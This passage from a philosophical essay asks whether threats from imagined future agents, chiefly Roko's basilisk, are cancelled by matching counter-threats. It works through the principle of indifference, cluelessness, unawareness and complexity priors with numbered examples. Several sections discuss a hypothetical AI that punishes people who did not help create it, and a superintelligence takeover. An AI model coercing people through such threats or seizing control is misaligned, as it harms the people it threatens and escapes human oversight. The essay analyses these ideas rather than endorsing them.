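Someone who applies the principle to a threat from an unknown agent might assign a probability of ⅓ to each of three possibilities: the threat is real, the counter-threat is real, or neither is. But the counter-threat could come from an agent who despises people who give in to intimidation, or from a rival of the agent you helped. If you list these separately, there are four possibilities with a probability of ¼ each, so *pT* falls to ¼ and *pC* rises to ½, even though you have learned nothing new about the world.

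A probability of ⅓ is also absurdly high for either agent. You could lower it by dividing "neither" into trillions of possibilities, but that would not change the ratio of *pT* to *pC*. To see how much that ratio matters, suppose you have an independent reason to put the total probability of threats and counter-threats at 2 × 10^−12, and you use the principle only to divide that total between them.

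| Kinds of threat | Kinds of counter-threat | *pT* | *pC* | Advantage of complying, in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 10^−12 | 1 × 10^−12 | −100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 × 10^−12 | 1.33 × 10^−12 | −767 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 × 10^−12 | 0.67 × 10^−12 | 567 |

So a person who wants to refuse can describe the counter-threats in more detail, and a person who wants to comply can do the same with the threats. A frightened person with a vivid imagination may add detail to the threats without meaning to.

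Many philosophers have concluded that no principle of this kind is true, and that probabilities should come from observed frequencies or from knowledge of how things work. Greaves mentions another view, suggested by the philosopher Roger White, that the principle may be sound but we are too quick to call our evidence symmetric. For example, "not red" covers far more colours than "red" does, so perhaps the evidence was never symmetric between them. If White is right, a person who wants to cancel a threat has to show that the evidence bears equally on both sides, which takes more than having no evidence in mind.

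### Lenman's objection

The best-known dispute about this principle began with an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on how good its consequences are. In *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that this view fails because nobody can predict the long-term consequences of their actions. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives one version of the argument. The Holocaust changed who was later born, and therefore much of what happened afterwards. So if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

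Trivial acts also change who is born. Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point at a slightly different time, and they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly an effect of stopping to help.

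The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that such effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks the opposite is more likely, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to explain why an act's good and bad effects won't more or less cancel out in the long run. If you toss a fair coin repeatedly, adding one to your total for heads and subtracting one for tails, the total averages zero over many runs. But in any single run it tends to move away from zero, and its average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. That distance is about 8 after a hundred tosses, 80 after ten thousand, and 800 after a million. An act with countless remote effects is like a very long run of tosses, so it will almost certainly turn out much better or much worse than the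 alternative, but nobody can say which.

Threats that cancel in the calculation work in the same way. If *pT* and *pC* are both 10^−12, refusing and complying each carry an expected harm of 1,000 units from these agents. Complying is therefore no safer than refusing, but someone who refuses when the threat is real still loses the whole 10^15 units.

### Greaves's counterpart stories

Greaves agrees with Lenman that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But people have to choose on the basis of expected value, and she thinks remote effects of this kind make no difference to it.

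Her reason is that every such story has an exact counterpart. Helping the old lady might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to an additional murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might also lead to that dictator, through a chain just like it and just as plausible. You should therefore be exactly as confident in one story as in the other, so they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. If this is true of all the unforeseeable effects, only the foreseeable ones matter. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, makes a similar point about saving a child. The expected value of doing so is one life saved, and our ignorance of the distant future doesn't change it.

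This doesn't justify dismissing a threat just because it is improbable. In a footnote, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if you have clear overall reason to think that one act makes it more likely than another does, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. A punishment with a one-in-a-trillion chance is therefore foreseeable if you have clear overall reason to think that refusing makes it more likely than complying does.

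Lenman had anticipated an answer like hers, and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference. Greaves agrees that it relies on some version of the principle, but thinks the example of the book on the shelf shows only that the unrestricted principle is false. She says almost any true principle becomes false if you generalise it far enough. She adds that people rely on indifference all the time. Doctors who use a trial to estimate the chance that a drug works have to start from some probability, and they usually start from one that favours no particular answer.

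She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but says we can still recognise the good cases. Mason (2004) was more resigned. In *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, she argued that we can't defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether, so consequentialists are no worse off than anyone else.

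When the subject is future agents, the medical example gives less support than it seems to. A trial keeps producing results, so two doctors who start with somewhat different probabilities will tend to agree eventually. We get no such results about future agents, so a person more or less keeps whatever probability she starts with.

The counterpart stories are more convincing, partly because they avoid the trouble with lists. If you split the story about helping the old lady into ten more detailed versions, its counterpart splits into ten matching versions, so the two sides stay equal however finely you divide them. But with the list of threats in the table, someone could add a second kind of counter-threat without a second kind of threat to match it.

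### When the reasons don't match

Cases like the old lady's, in which the evidence about remote effects is symmetric, are what Greaves calls simple cluelessness. She thinks they pose no real problem. Complex cluelessness is harder, and arises when three conditions hold:

1. You have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another.
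2. You have some reasons to think the reverse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rate it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving a child also increases the population, the child may later have children, and lower child mortality affects how many children other families choose to have. People disagree about whether the world already has too many people or too few. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that outside money for health services may make governments less likely to provide good ones themselves.

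These further effects could easily outweigh the benefit to the child, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. But the arguments that the world is overpopulated rely on different facts and values from the arguments that it is underpopulated. Greaves says that no plausible principle requires you to be 50% confident in a claim whenever the arguments for and against it are inconclusive. Duncan's comparison between scripture and morality had the same structure.

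She is much more tentative about this than about the simple cases. Choosing a career, having children and giving up caffeine all seem to meet her three conditions, yet most people make these choices without feeling clueless. She thinks this suggests that she may not have found the true source of the discomfort people feel about charity. But people's ease with these choices doesn't make the two sides symmetric, and only symmetry would justify treating them as equal.

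### Two chairs

Critics on internet forums have argued that there is no sharp line between simple and complex cluelessness, and that people who think they have found a simple case haven't looked hard enough. Suppose you walk into a hall with two empty chairs, one on each side of the aisle. This seems as good an example of evidential symmetry as any. But one chair is a little closer, so taking it will save you a few seconds, and it may put you nearer to a conversation you would enjoy overhearing. The other looks slightly older, and so slightly more likely to have splinters. Each of these differences could have further effects, and you have some idea which way some of them would go.

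Even the example of the old lady may not be a simple case. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, suggests that old ladies may tell their grandchildren about the kindness of strangers. The grandchildren may then grow up to be more generous and give to the sort of charity that Greaves considers a complex case. Being rude to an old lady is not equally likely to make her grandchildren generous, so this possibility has no exact counterpart.

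The critics prefer to treat symmetry as a matter of degree. They think you don't need perfect symmetry to explain why you should just sit down. Thinking about the chairs takes time and probably won't reveal a large difference, and you have better things to do.

The best reply starts by pointing out that symmetry depends on the evidence you have when you choose. If you haven't noticed that one chair is older, its age gives you no reason to avoid it. Noticing this later doesn't show that your earlier credences were wrong.

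Greaves could also apply her distinction to separate effects instead of to the whole act. Yim has found one effect of helping old ladies that has no counterpart, but the stories about dictators and accidental delays still cancel. Your choice then depends on the effects that remain after you remove every exactly matched pair, and these may be simple or very hard to judge. This seems to me to describe the calculation correctly, but it concedes that whole acts are rarely simple cases.

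A small leftover difference in probability also matters little when the stakes are ordinary. If one chair is very slightly more likely to have a splinter, you lose almost nothing by ignoring that. But the larger a threatened harm is, the closer to equal the probabilities must be before you can ignore the difference, so one too small to matter when choosing a chair could decide whether to give in to a threat. The lack of a sharp line is therefore a bigger problem for threats than for the cases the critics had in mind.

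### Which kind a future agent's threat belongs to

You can test a threat by writing out its story, swapping "comply" and "refuse" wherever they appear, and asking whether anything you know makes one version more plausible than the other.

Suppose some future being may torture everyone who put on their left shoe first this morning. Another may torture everyone who put on their right shoe first. Nothing you know about the world favours either story, so this is as clear a case of simple cluelessness as any. You should give the two stories the same credence and put your shoes on in whichever order you like.

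The case for treating Roko's basilisk the same way is that there is no more evidence for it than for the shoes. Roko made the agent up and could as easily have given it the opposite demand. If all you know about an agent is that somebody imagined it, you have no evidence about what it would want from you.

The case for complex cluelessness is that Roko gave his AI a purpose as well as a demand. The punishment was supposed to make people work harder to bring about a good future. If you reverse the demand but keep the purpose, the threat no longer makes sense, because an AI with that purpose wouldn't want to discourage help. An agent who punishes helpers needs a different purpose, such as serving a rival project or discouraging people from giving in to threats. There are therefore specific reasons on both sides, but they differ in kind, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.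 On this reading, the threat meets all three of Greaves's conditions.

The case for complexity seems stronger when a demand would help the agent who makes it. In the shoes example, the reversed story is exactly as good only because the demand has so little to do with anyone's purposes. A person therefore can't dismiss the basilisk just by reversing it. The basilisk may still be unlikely, since a purpose that makes sense in a story may give a real agent no reason to follow through.

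A threat may also fall into neither group. Complex cluelessness requires reasons on both sides, and merely imagining an agent who would punish you for complying gives you no reason to expect one. If you had a good reason to expect punishment for refusing and none to expect it for complying, the threat would be more probable than the counter-threat, and you wouldn't be clueless.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

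So far the comparison has covered only agents that somebody has described, but *pT* and *pC* are totals that also include agents nobody has imagined. Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of some of the possibilities. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which you know what the possibilities are but not which is true.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni discusses the problem for people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He uses "awareness set" for the hypotheses you have thought of, and puts every other possibility into a single catch-all. Since you know nothing about its contents, you might expect the catch-all to add equally to both sides.

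Even a small imbalance could change the answer. Suppose the threats you have thought of have a total probability of 10^−12, and the counter-threats you have thought of match them exactly, so the two cancel. If the catch-all could add anything from 0 to 3 × 10^−13 to either total, complying could be anywhere from 400 units worse than refusing to 200 units better.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons for doubting that the catch-all balances. One is that the hypotheses people think of are not a fair sample. They depend on what a person finds interesting, whom she talks to, and whether she is already inclined to act. He compares this to searching under a streetlight with no reason to think the streetlight was chosen at random.

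This could happen with threats. People repeat stories about machines that punish the disobedient because the stories are frightening, so they may have thought of more threats than counter-threats. But a person who badly wants to refuse may invent extra counter-threats, which would bias her list the other way. She may not be able to tell which bias is stronger.

Another difficulty is that the hypotheses on the list are vague. DiGiovanni's example is the hypothesis that an artificial superintelligence with goals unlike ours takes over. In one version, the superintelligence fills the reachable universe with paperclips, and in another, it leaves 1% of that universe to humans. One reasonable person might give these versions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might reverse them. The hypothesis that a future AI punishes people who refused to help is no more precise. It covers agents that would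 punish only people who understood the demand, agents that would punish almost everyone, and agents with different ideas of what counts as help.

DiGiovanni's post *Cluelessness* (2026), which shares its main title with Greaves's paper, adds an argument about discovery. If someone points out a plausible counter-threat that you had missed, you should add it to *pC*, but you should also reconsider what else you may have missed. You may be bad at thinking of counter-threats, in which case there may be many more, or that may have been the only important one. Either way, he argues, you no longer have grounds for treating the rest of the catch-all as balanced.

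This doesn't show that the catch-all was unbalanced before the discovery. If the bent coin lands heads on the first toss, you should become a little more confident that the bend favours heads. You knew in advance that this toss would upset the symmetry one way or the other, and you were still right to start at 0.5. Similarly, the possible discoveries of new threats and new counter-threats might balance until you make one.

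The comparison with the coin works only if the possible discoveries on the two sides are symmetric, as heads and tails are. DiGiovanni's point about biased samples is a reason to doubt this symmetry, so it supports his conclusion better than the argument about discovery does alone.

As DiGiovanni reports, Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness challenges precise expected values no more fundamentally than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases people lack information and can still make trade-offs. MacAskill has also suggested treating the unknown good and bad consequences as cancelling in expectation, because we don't know which outweigh the others. DiGiovanni replies that this ignorance doesn't imply that they balance exactly. He is right that it doesn't follow automatically, but someone who thinks a rational person must always settle on a single number will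 want to know which number he would choose instead.

DiGiovanni's argument may also prove too much. Nobody has thought of every possible consequence of buying a sandwich, but that is no reason to suspend judgment about whether to buy one. DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgment when we understand how the relevant things work and have often succeeded in similar situations. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 essay replying to him, objects that it is unclear which decisions we understand well enough to trust our judgment.

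Wherever we draw the line between ignorance that justifies equal probabilities and ignorance that doesn't, a threat from an unknown future agent belongs in the second group. Nobody understands how such an agent would form its intentions or has a record of dealing with one successfully. DiGiovanni wrote about people trying to improve the whole future, not about someone worried about her own punishment. But Greaves notes that cluelessness has the same structure when a person cares only about her own family, and the catch-all contains the same unknown agents in either case.

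Being unaware of some possibilities does less to undermine equal probabilities when you are choosing which shoe to put on first. For every possible being that cares about this choice, including those nobody has imagined, there is another with the opposite preference. You can know this without listing them, because the two acts are so alike that swapping them in a story about one being gives you the story about its opposite. This symmetry isn't guaranteed when someone demands your money or your life's work. Giving up your savings and keeping them are very different acts, and unknown agents may care about them for very different reasons.

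## Compare the simplicity of threat and counter-threat

When the evidence doesn't show that a threat and its opposite are equally probable, you could still ask which is simpler. People often choose between explanations this way. If a picture has fallen off the wall, a loose nail is a better guess than a burglar who broke in, knocked it down and left without taking anything. Philosophers call this preference for simpler explanations Occam's razor.

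Roko's basilisk harms people who refuse to help it. The usual counter-threat is a second agent who harms anyone who obeyed the first. The second story seems to include all of the first and add to it, so it looks more complicated and less likely. If so, the two threats don't cancel, and even a slight difference in likelihood can favour complying.

### Description length

To test this argument, you need a way to measure simplicity. One measure is description length, the number of bits (0s and 1s) in the shortest description of something in a chosen language. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* suggests using a general-purpose programming language such as C or Pascal. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a sequence *x* is then the length of the shortest program in that language that prints *x* and stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin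 independently developed this idea in the 1960s.

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses is just as long, but it almost certainly has no pattern that a program could use, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole record.

A thing's size is therefore a poor guide to its description length, which is why the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging* could raise the stakes so much with only a slightly longer description. From here on, the harm stays at 10^15 units.

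### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and feed the results to a computer as a program. The chance that your tosses spell out a particular 10-bit program is 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. For an 11-bit program it is half that. The programming language must not allow a complete program to be the beginning of a longer one, so that the computer can tell where a program ends. This also keeps the probabilities of all the programs from adding up to more than 1.

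Several programs may print the same thing, so the chance that the computer prints *x* is a sum:

*m*(*x*) = the sum of 2^−|*p*| over every program *p* that prints *x*,

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. This is Solomonoff's prior. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) includes a theorem that *m*(*x*) always equals 2^−*K*(*x*) to within a constant factor, so for most purposes you can look only at the shortest program. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* applies the same formula to hypotheses. A hypothesis that takes *K* bits to describe gets a starting probability of 2^−*K*, which turns Occam's razor into a number.

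A rule of this kind is a complexity prior. If one hypothesis is *b* bits longer than another, its starting probability is 2^−*b* times as large. Evidence can change this ratio only if the two hypotheses lead you to expect different observations.

The complexity prior also avoids the problem that lists cause for the principle of indifference. If you split a counter-threat into two equally detailed versions, specifying either one takes an extra bit, so each version gets half the probability and the total stays the same.

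### Three extra bits

In the worked example the threat has a probability of 10^−12. If that figure came from a complexity prior alone, it would correspond to about 40 bits, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. Now suppose there is one counter-threat, and its shortest description is three bits longer. Its probability is 2^−3 times that of the threat, which is one eighth, or 1.25 × 10^−13. The advantage of complying is

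(10^−12 − 1.25 × 10^−13) × 10^15 − 100 = 875 − 100 = 775 units.

Other gaps give these results:

| Extra bits in the counter-threat | *pC* as a share of *pT* | Advantage of complying, in units |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (it is one bit shorter) | 200% | −1,100 |
| 0 | 100% | −100 |
| 0.15 | about 90% | about 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 400 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 775 |
| 10 | about 0.1% | 899 |

Refusing is right only if *pC* is at least 90% of *pT*, so complying is better if the counter-threat is more than about 0.15 bits more complex than the threat. A single program's length is a whole number of bits, but the difference can be a fraction of a bit when several programs contribute to each probability. If the threatened harm were 10^18 units, any difference above about 0.00014 bits would be enough to make complying better.

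In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that insisted on working out complexities and probabilities instead of dismissing them as small. He worried that unless the probabilities of the competing scenarios cancelled exactly, tiny differences between them would dominate everything the AI did. He thought Pascal's original Wager was easier to deal with, because one infinite reward is the same size as another and it is easy to argue that they cancel.

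Someone who accepts the complexity prior can't dismiss the argument for complying by saying that the threat is only a little simpler than the counter-threat. If the argument fails, it must be because the threat isn't reliably simpler.

### An agent who punishes obedience

The argument that the counter-threat is longer looks strongest when you write the two hypotheses out:

- An agent A will harm everyone who refuses to give it money.
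- An agent B will harm everyone who obeys A.

The second sentence is shorter, but nobody could understand it without knowing who A is and what A demands. A program for a world containing B would also need that information.

How much this adds depends on how much the program can reuse. A program that already describes an agent who punishes people can create a second one by copying the first and changing a detail, which might take only a few bits. If it instead had to describe A in 40 bits and then B in another 40, the counter-threat would have a probability of about 10^−24 and would make practically no difference.

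If B can exist only where A does, you don't need to count bits. A combination of two things can't be more probable than either one alone, so the counter-threat can't be more probable than the threat. For the two harms to come close enough to cancelling, B would have to exist in at least 90% of the possible worlds that contain A. This holds in every programming language and is a good reason not to rely on a counter-threat that is just the first agent's enemy.

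But B doesn't have to depend on A in this way. Someone could read about A in a blog post and obey it even if A never exists, and B could punish them anyway. B's description then has to include the demand and the possibility that some people might obey it, but not a working A.

One LessWrong user asked about an endless series of agents, in which each one punishes people for obeying the one before. The first agent punishes refusal, the second punishes compliance, the third punishes refusal again, and so on. Suppose each agent takes three bits more to describe than the previous one. As a share of *pT*, the threats minus the counter-threats come to

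1 − 1/8 + 1/64 − 1/512 + … = 8/9.

Complying is then about 789 units ahead. If each new agent added less than three bits of complexity, the lead would be smaller, but complying would stay more than 400 units ahead as long as each agent added some complexity and the series never ended. Extending the series forever therefore doesn't help a person who wants to refuse.

### Reversing the condition

You can form many counter-threats by keeping the original agent and reversing the condition under which it punishes people. This may make the description only slightly longer, or even shorter. Consider three languages that each use three bits for the word “not” and differ only in which acts have their own word.

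| Acts with their own word | The threat | The counter-threat | Advantage of complying, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing only | Harm those who refuse | Harm those who do not refuse | 775 |
| Complying only | Harm those who do not comply | Harm those who comply | −7,100 |
| Both, with words of equal length | Harm those who refuse | Harm those who comply | −100 |

The calculation uses a *pT* of 10^−12 throughout. The agents are the same in every row, but the result favours complying under the first language and strongly favours refusing under the second.

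Readers of *Pascal's Mugging* had a similar argument in the comments. One argued that you can ignore the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP will destroy the universe, because typing it is just as likely to save the universe. Another replied that these are different scenarios, and asked what the two probabilities would be if a machine calculated them with no bias toward making them cancel. The second reader seems right, because although "save" and "destroy" are opposites in English, a program for a world in which typing a word saves the universe could be longer or shorter than a program for one in which it destroys the universe.

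A person who thinks the threat is simpler can reply that an agent's demands aren't usually a separate item in its description. A chess program doesn't need a line of code telling it to value its queen, because the queen's value follows from the aim of winning. Likewise, an AI's demand might follow from its goal. Reversing the demand would then require a different goal, and the threat and counter-threat would differ in simplicity by as much as the two goals do.

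This makes the comparison harder to rig, but it doesn't settle which side is simpler. In one LessWrong discussion, a user worried about the basilisk said that an AI that wants to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water is more likely than an AI with exactly the opposite goal, because the opposite goal is probably much more complicated. This is doubtful if complexity is measured by description length, since a program that scores outcomes by counting water planets needs only a minus sign to score them the opposite way. People may be less likely to build the second AI, but that would be because of what people tend to build and would have little to do with the program's length.

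### Opponents with their own descriptions

Another user in the same discussion suggested two AIs that both want to come into existence and hate each other. If you help the first, the second will torture you. This sounds like a counter-threat that depends on the first AI, but it can have a general description of its own. Compare these two rules:

- Harm everyone who did not help me.
- Harm everyone who helped a rival of mine.

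Neither rule names another agent, and it is hard to see why the second should be much longer.

If both AIs follow the first rule, they are like the two muggers who each want your wallet, and refusing both doesn't keep you safe. But if the second AI harms only people who helped a rival, refusing to help anyone keeps you safe from it, and its threat is a true counter-threat to the first AI's demand.

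An opponent could also be unrelated to either AI, such as an agent who despises people for giving in to intimidation. This agent would punish you for obeying the basilisk, the mugger or a schoolyard bully. Its description doesn't mention any particular threat, so adding details to the basilisk story makes the basilisk less probable without changing the probability of this agent.

### Which language to count in

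All these bit counts depend on the choice of language, but description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls this the invariance theorem and gives LISP and Python as an example.

You can write an interpreter in LISP that runs Python programs. If you put the interpreter in front of any Python program, you have a LISP program that does the same job. So the shortest LISP program for a task is never longer than the shortest Python program plus the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction, with an interpreter for LISP written in Python.

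This is reassuring when there is a lot of data. If the shortest description of a long record runs to ten million bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes hardly any difference. But the MDL tutorial warns that the theorem is not very informative for small samples. Comparing two threats is an extreme case, because there is no data from either agent and the decision can depend on a fraction of a bit.

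The theorem also limits only how far each length can move, so different lengths can move by different amounts. Suppose that when you switch languages, the threat becomes two bits longer and the counter-threat two bits shorter. A counter-threat that had been three bits longer than the threat is now one bit shorter. If you again keep *pT* at 10^−12, complying goes from 775 units ahead to 1,100 units behind, although no description has changed by more than two bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that adding a constant to the length multiplies the probability by a constant. Here a multiplier of about 1.1 is enough to change the decision.

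Someone could even design a language to get the answer they wanted. They could take any existing language, put a 1 in front of every program, and add a new program, the single digit 0, that prints a full description of a world with the basilisk in it. The new language can do everything the old one could with programs one bit longer, so the invariance theorem still applies. But the basilisk world now has a one-bit description and a starting probability of at least one half.

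An agent that only makes predictions can recover from a bad choice of language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when such an agent uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a sequence that follows a fixed computable rule, the complexity of the sequence limits the number of mistakes it makes. A different language changes that limit only by a constant, so the mistakes still stop eventually. AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions, has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences. A person deciding whether to obey a threat is in AIXI's position because she has to act and may never get the chance to learn that her starting probabilities were wrong.

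One remedy is to allow only natural languages, meaning ones that nobody designed to favour a particular answer. You could require the language to have a short interpreter in some standard language, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, you would then have to choose the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this choice one of the outstanding problems in the field. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding things as digits, and suggests that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. That may help with numbers and sequences, but nobody has proposed a natural encoding for obedience, punishment or help, and a merely reasonable one would not be precise enough.

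*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* treats the constant as less of a problem, saying that it is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. That would be enough to rule out the one-digit basilisk. It would also support calling a very long and arbitrary story less likely than a short one, since a change of language that shifted each length by a few thousand bits wouldn't close a gap of a million. It wouldn't settle whether a gap of three bits reflects anything more than the choice of language.

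Even after you have chosen a language, no general method can find the shortest program for every sequence. If someone shows you a 43-bit program for the counter-threat, you know its description length is at most 43 bits, but a shorter program may exist. The three-bit gap in the example might only mean that nobody has found a shorter program for the counter-threat.

### Adding up the complicated rivals

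So far there has been only one counter-threat. If there were eight, each three bits longer than the threat, each would have an eighth of its probability. Together they would match it, the two large harms would cancel, and complying would be 100 units worse. With seven, *pC* would be 87.5% of *pT*, and complying would still be 25 units better. (These sums assume that no two of the counter-threats are true together, or that each agent would do its own separate 10^15 units of harm.)

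Three bits can distinguish eight possibilities, so the three extra bits in a counter-threat's description might record which of eight motives an agent has for punishing obedience. If all eight motives lead to the same punishment, then "an agent who punishes obedience, for one of these motives" takes no more bits to describe than the threat. Comparing the simplest threat with only one detailed counter-threat therefore makes punishment for obedience look less likely than it is.

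Less probable rivals can matter too, if there are enough of them:

| Extra bits | Number of counter-threats | Each one as a share of *pT* | All of them as a share of *pT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 1/32 | 25% |
| 10 | 640 | 1/1,024 | 62.5% |

The probabilities of these 649 counter-threats add up to 100% of *pT*. Most of that total comes from the 640 that are most tempting to ignore, because each is less than a thousandth as likely as the threat. There could be many more counter-threats like these, since the probabilities of all programs can add up to as much as 1, which is a trillion times *pT*.

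*The Algorithmic Regulator* reports that once you know what a program has printed, the chance that it was at least *k* bits longer than the shortest possible one is at most a constant times 2^−*k*. This theorem limits the contribution of long programs only among programs that print the same thing. “Some agent will harm you if you comply” is true in an enormous number of different worlds, each with its own shortest program, so the theorem doesn't show that long programs contribute little to the probability of that threat.

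For the same reason, you can't find the probability of a statement by counting its bits. As one LessWrong user pointed out, “A and B and C and D” is about as long as “A or B or C or D”, yet it can never be more probable. The user also gave the example of a coin that belongs to the best friend of your brother's wife's first son. The statement that this coin will land heads if he tosses it is long, but its probability is one half. Solomonoff's prior applies to programs that generate a complete record of what you observe, so to find the probability of a looser statement you have to add up the probabilities of all the programs that make it true.

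Some complicated agents would also punish refusal, for various motives, and a fair comparison has to add them to *pT*. If every extra detail that could apply to a counter-threat could equally apply to a threat, the two sums would grow in proportion and the original gap would remain. But there is no reason to expect the details to match so neatly. Showing that the most famous threat is simpler than the most famous counter-threat compares only one term from each sum, and nobody knows how to calculate either total.

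### The simplest god

Philosophers had the same dispute about gods. Pasternack lists some of the stranger gods that critics have put into Pascal's table, including one who insists that people step on every third crack in the sidewalk and one who rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. He adds his own, who requires everyone to wear purple slippers indoors. Some defenders of the Wager reply that such gods are too complicated to take seriously.

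William Lycan and George Schlesinger gave the best-known version of this reply in 1989. When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists generally prefer the simplest, and Lycan and Schlesinger recommended choosing among gods the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought this favoured an absolutely perfect God, because all the other traditional attributes follow from perfection. A lesser god would need a longer account of what it could do and what it wanted.

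Their argument works fairly well against the purple-slippers god, since nothing in the idea of a god suggests an interest in purple slippers. But that god matters little to someone deciding between belief and non-belief, because people can wear slippers either way. The rival that threatens the Wager is a god who favours non-believers. "A perfect God who saves only believers" and "a perfect God who saves only non-believers" are nearly the same length, and both have whatever simplicity perfection brings.

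A defender could say that perfection determines whom God would save, so the second description contradicts itself. Duncan argued that the first one does too, since a perfect being wouldn't deny anyone salvation over an innocent belief. The disagreement is then about morality, and comparing simplicity can't resolve it. Perfection may also not be simple. It is one word in English, but nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises it.

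In *Betting on God* (1999), Bradley Armour-Garb argued against Lycan and Schlesinger that considerations of simplicity don't help. He held that borrowing the methods of empirical science doesn't solve the problem of choosing among equally probable gods, and he offered another solution that he thought was closer to Pascal's own intuitions.

Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejected the appeal to the simplest religious hypothesis along with the other solutions. He considered it closely related to Jordan's appeal to tradition and argued that it fails for similar reasons. Part of his case against Jordan was that a hypothesis can be possible without being traditional, and that some traditional hypotheses, such as Buddhism, defeat the Wager. Similarly, a more complicated god is less probable but still possible, and some of the gods that cause problems for Pascal's argument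 aren't complicated.

Saka's objection is weaker against a complexity prior than against a rule that excludes every god but the simplest. The complexity prior gives longer hypotheses less weight but doesn't exclude them, so someone who uses it can agree with Saka that the rivals belong in the table and still claim that the simplest god has the most weight. Answering that claim requires the other objections, about the choice of language and the combined weight of the rivals.

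### The basilisk as a focal point

The LessWrong user who was worried about the basilisk also used simplicity in another way. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, if two friends lose each other in an unfamiliar town and have no phones, both may go to the main square because each expects the other to think of it.

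The user argued that the simplest form of the basilisk stands out because far more people have heard of it than of any rival, and Roko's post is notorious. Future AIs with very different goals might therefore settle on the same threat, particularly if, as the user also claimed, nearly all of them would want to exist. The opposite threat, from an AI that punishes people for obeying the basilisk, is much less well known. On this view, the basilisk's threat is more probable than its short description alone would suggest, because many agents might adopt it.

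The main reply was that a focal point for people who know almost nothing about future AI has very little influence on which AI comes to exist, because that will depend on how the technology develops. The worried user accepted this but thought fame could still affect how an AI behaves once it exists. The other person answered that AIs without human values have no particular reason to act together, since they may differ from one another as much as they differ from us.

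The reply is stronger than the user allowed. Friends in a strange town go to the square because they want to meet, and each gains if the other goes there too. The basilisk's fame might help a person guess which threat an AI would make, if it made one, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to make one. Fame also helps both sides of the argument, because anyone who has heard of the basilisk has probably also heard that people should ignore it, and most people who discuss it say so.

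Another participant suggested a different focal point. Agents could agree to stop anyone from deliberately making the world worse by another agent's standards, which is what carrying out a threat does. The participant thought this norm was simpler and stood out more than the many specific reasons an agent might have for hurting people. The norm fits in one sentence that covers every threat, while each threat has to specify who must do what for whom. The worried user agreed, but feared that the AIs humans build might be unusual and might not belong to the group that keeps the norm.

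If the agents who keep this norm just refrain from making threats, they lower *pT* and add nothing to *pC*. Without counter-threats, *pT* would have to fall from 10^−12 to below 10^−13 before refusing became the better choice. But the participant who proposed the norm also promised to oppose anyone who helps those who break it. An agent who enforced that second rule by punishing people for giving in would be making a counter-threat, which could be described without mentioning the basilisk. The objections about language apply to this norm too, so being able to state it in one English sentence is weak evidence that future agents would adopt it.

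## Weigh the evidence and the agent's incentives

A complexity prior assigns a threat a probability before you have any evidence. If a stranger then demands your wallet, that is evidence, so you should revise the probability. You should also ask what he would gain by carrying out the threat, because an agent can want something from you and still have no reason to punish you for keeping it.

### What asking for a wallet reveals

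Bostrom's mugger thinks his word must count for something. Hiller and Hasan argue in a footnote that it counts against him. They use Bayes' rule, which gives the credence you should have in a hypothesis after you see some evidence:

P(powers | mugging) = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* is P(mugging | powers) × P(powers), *B* is P(mugging | no powers) × P(no powers), and the vertical bar means "given".

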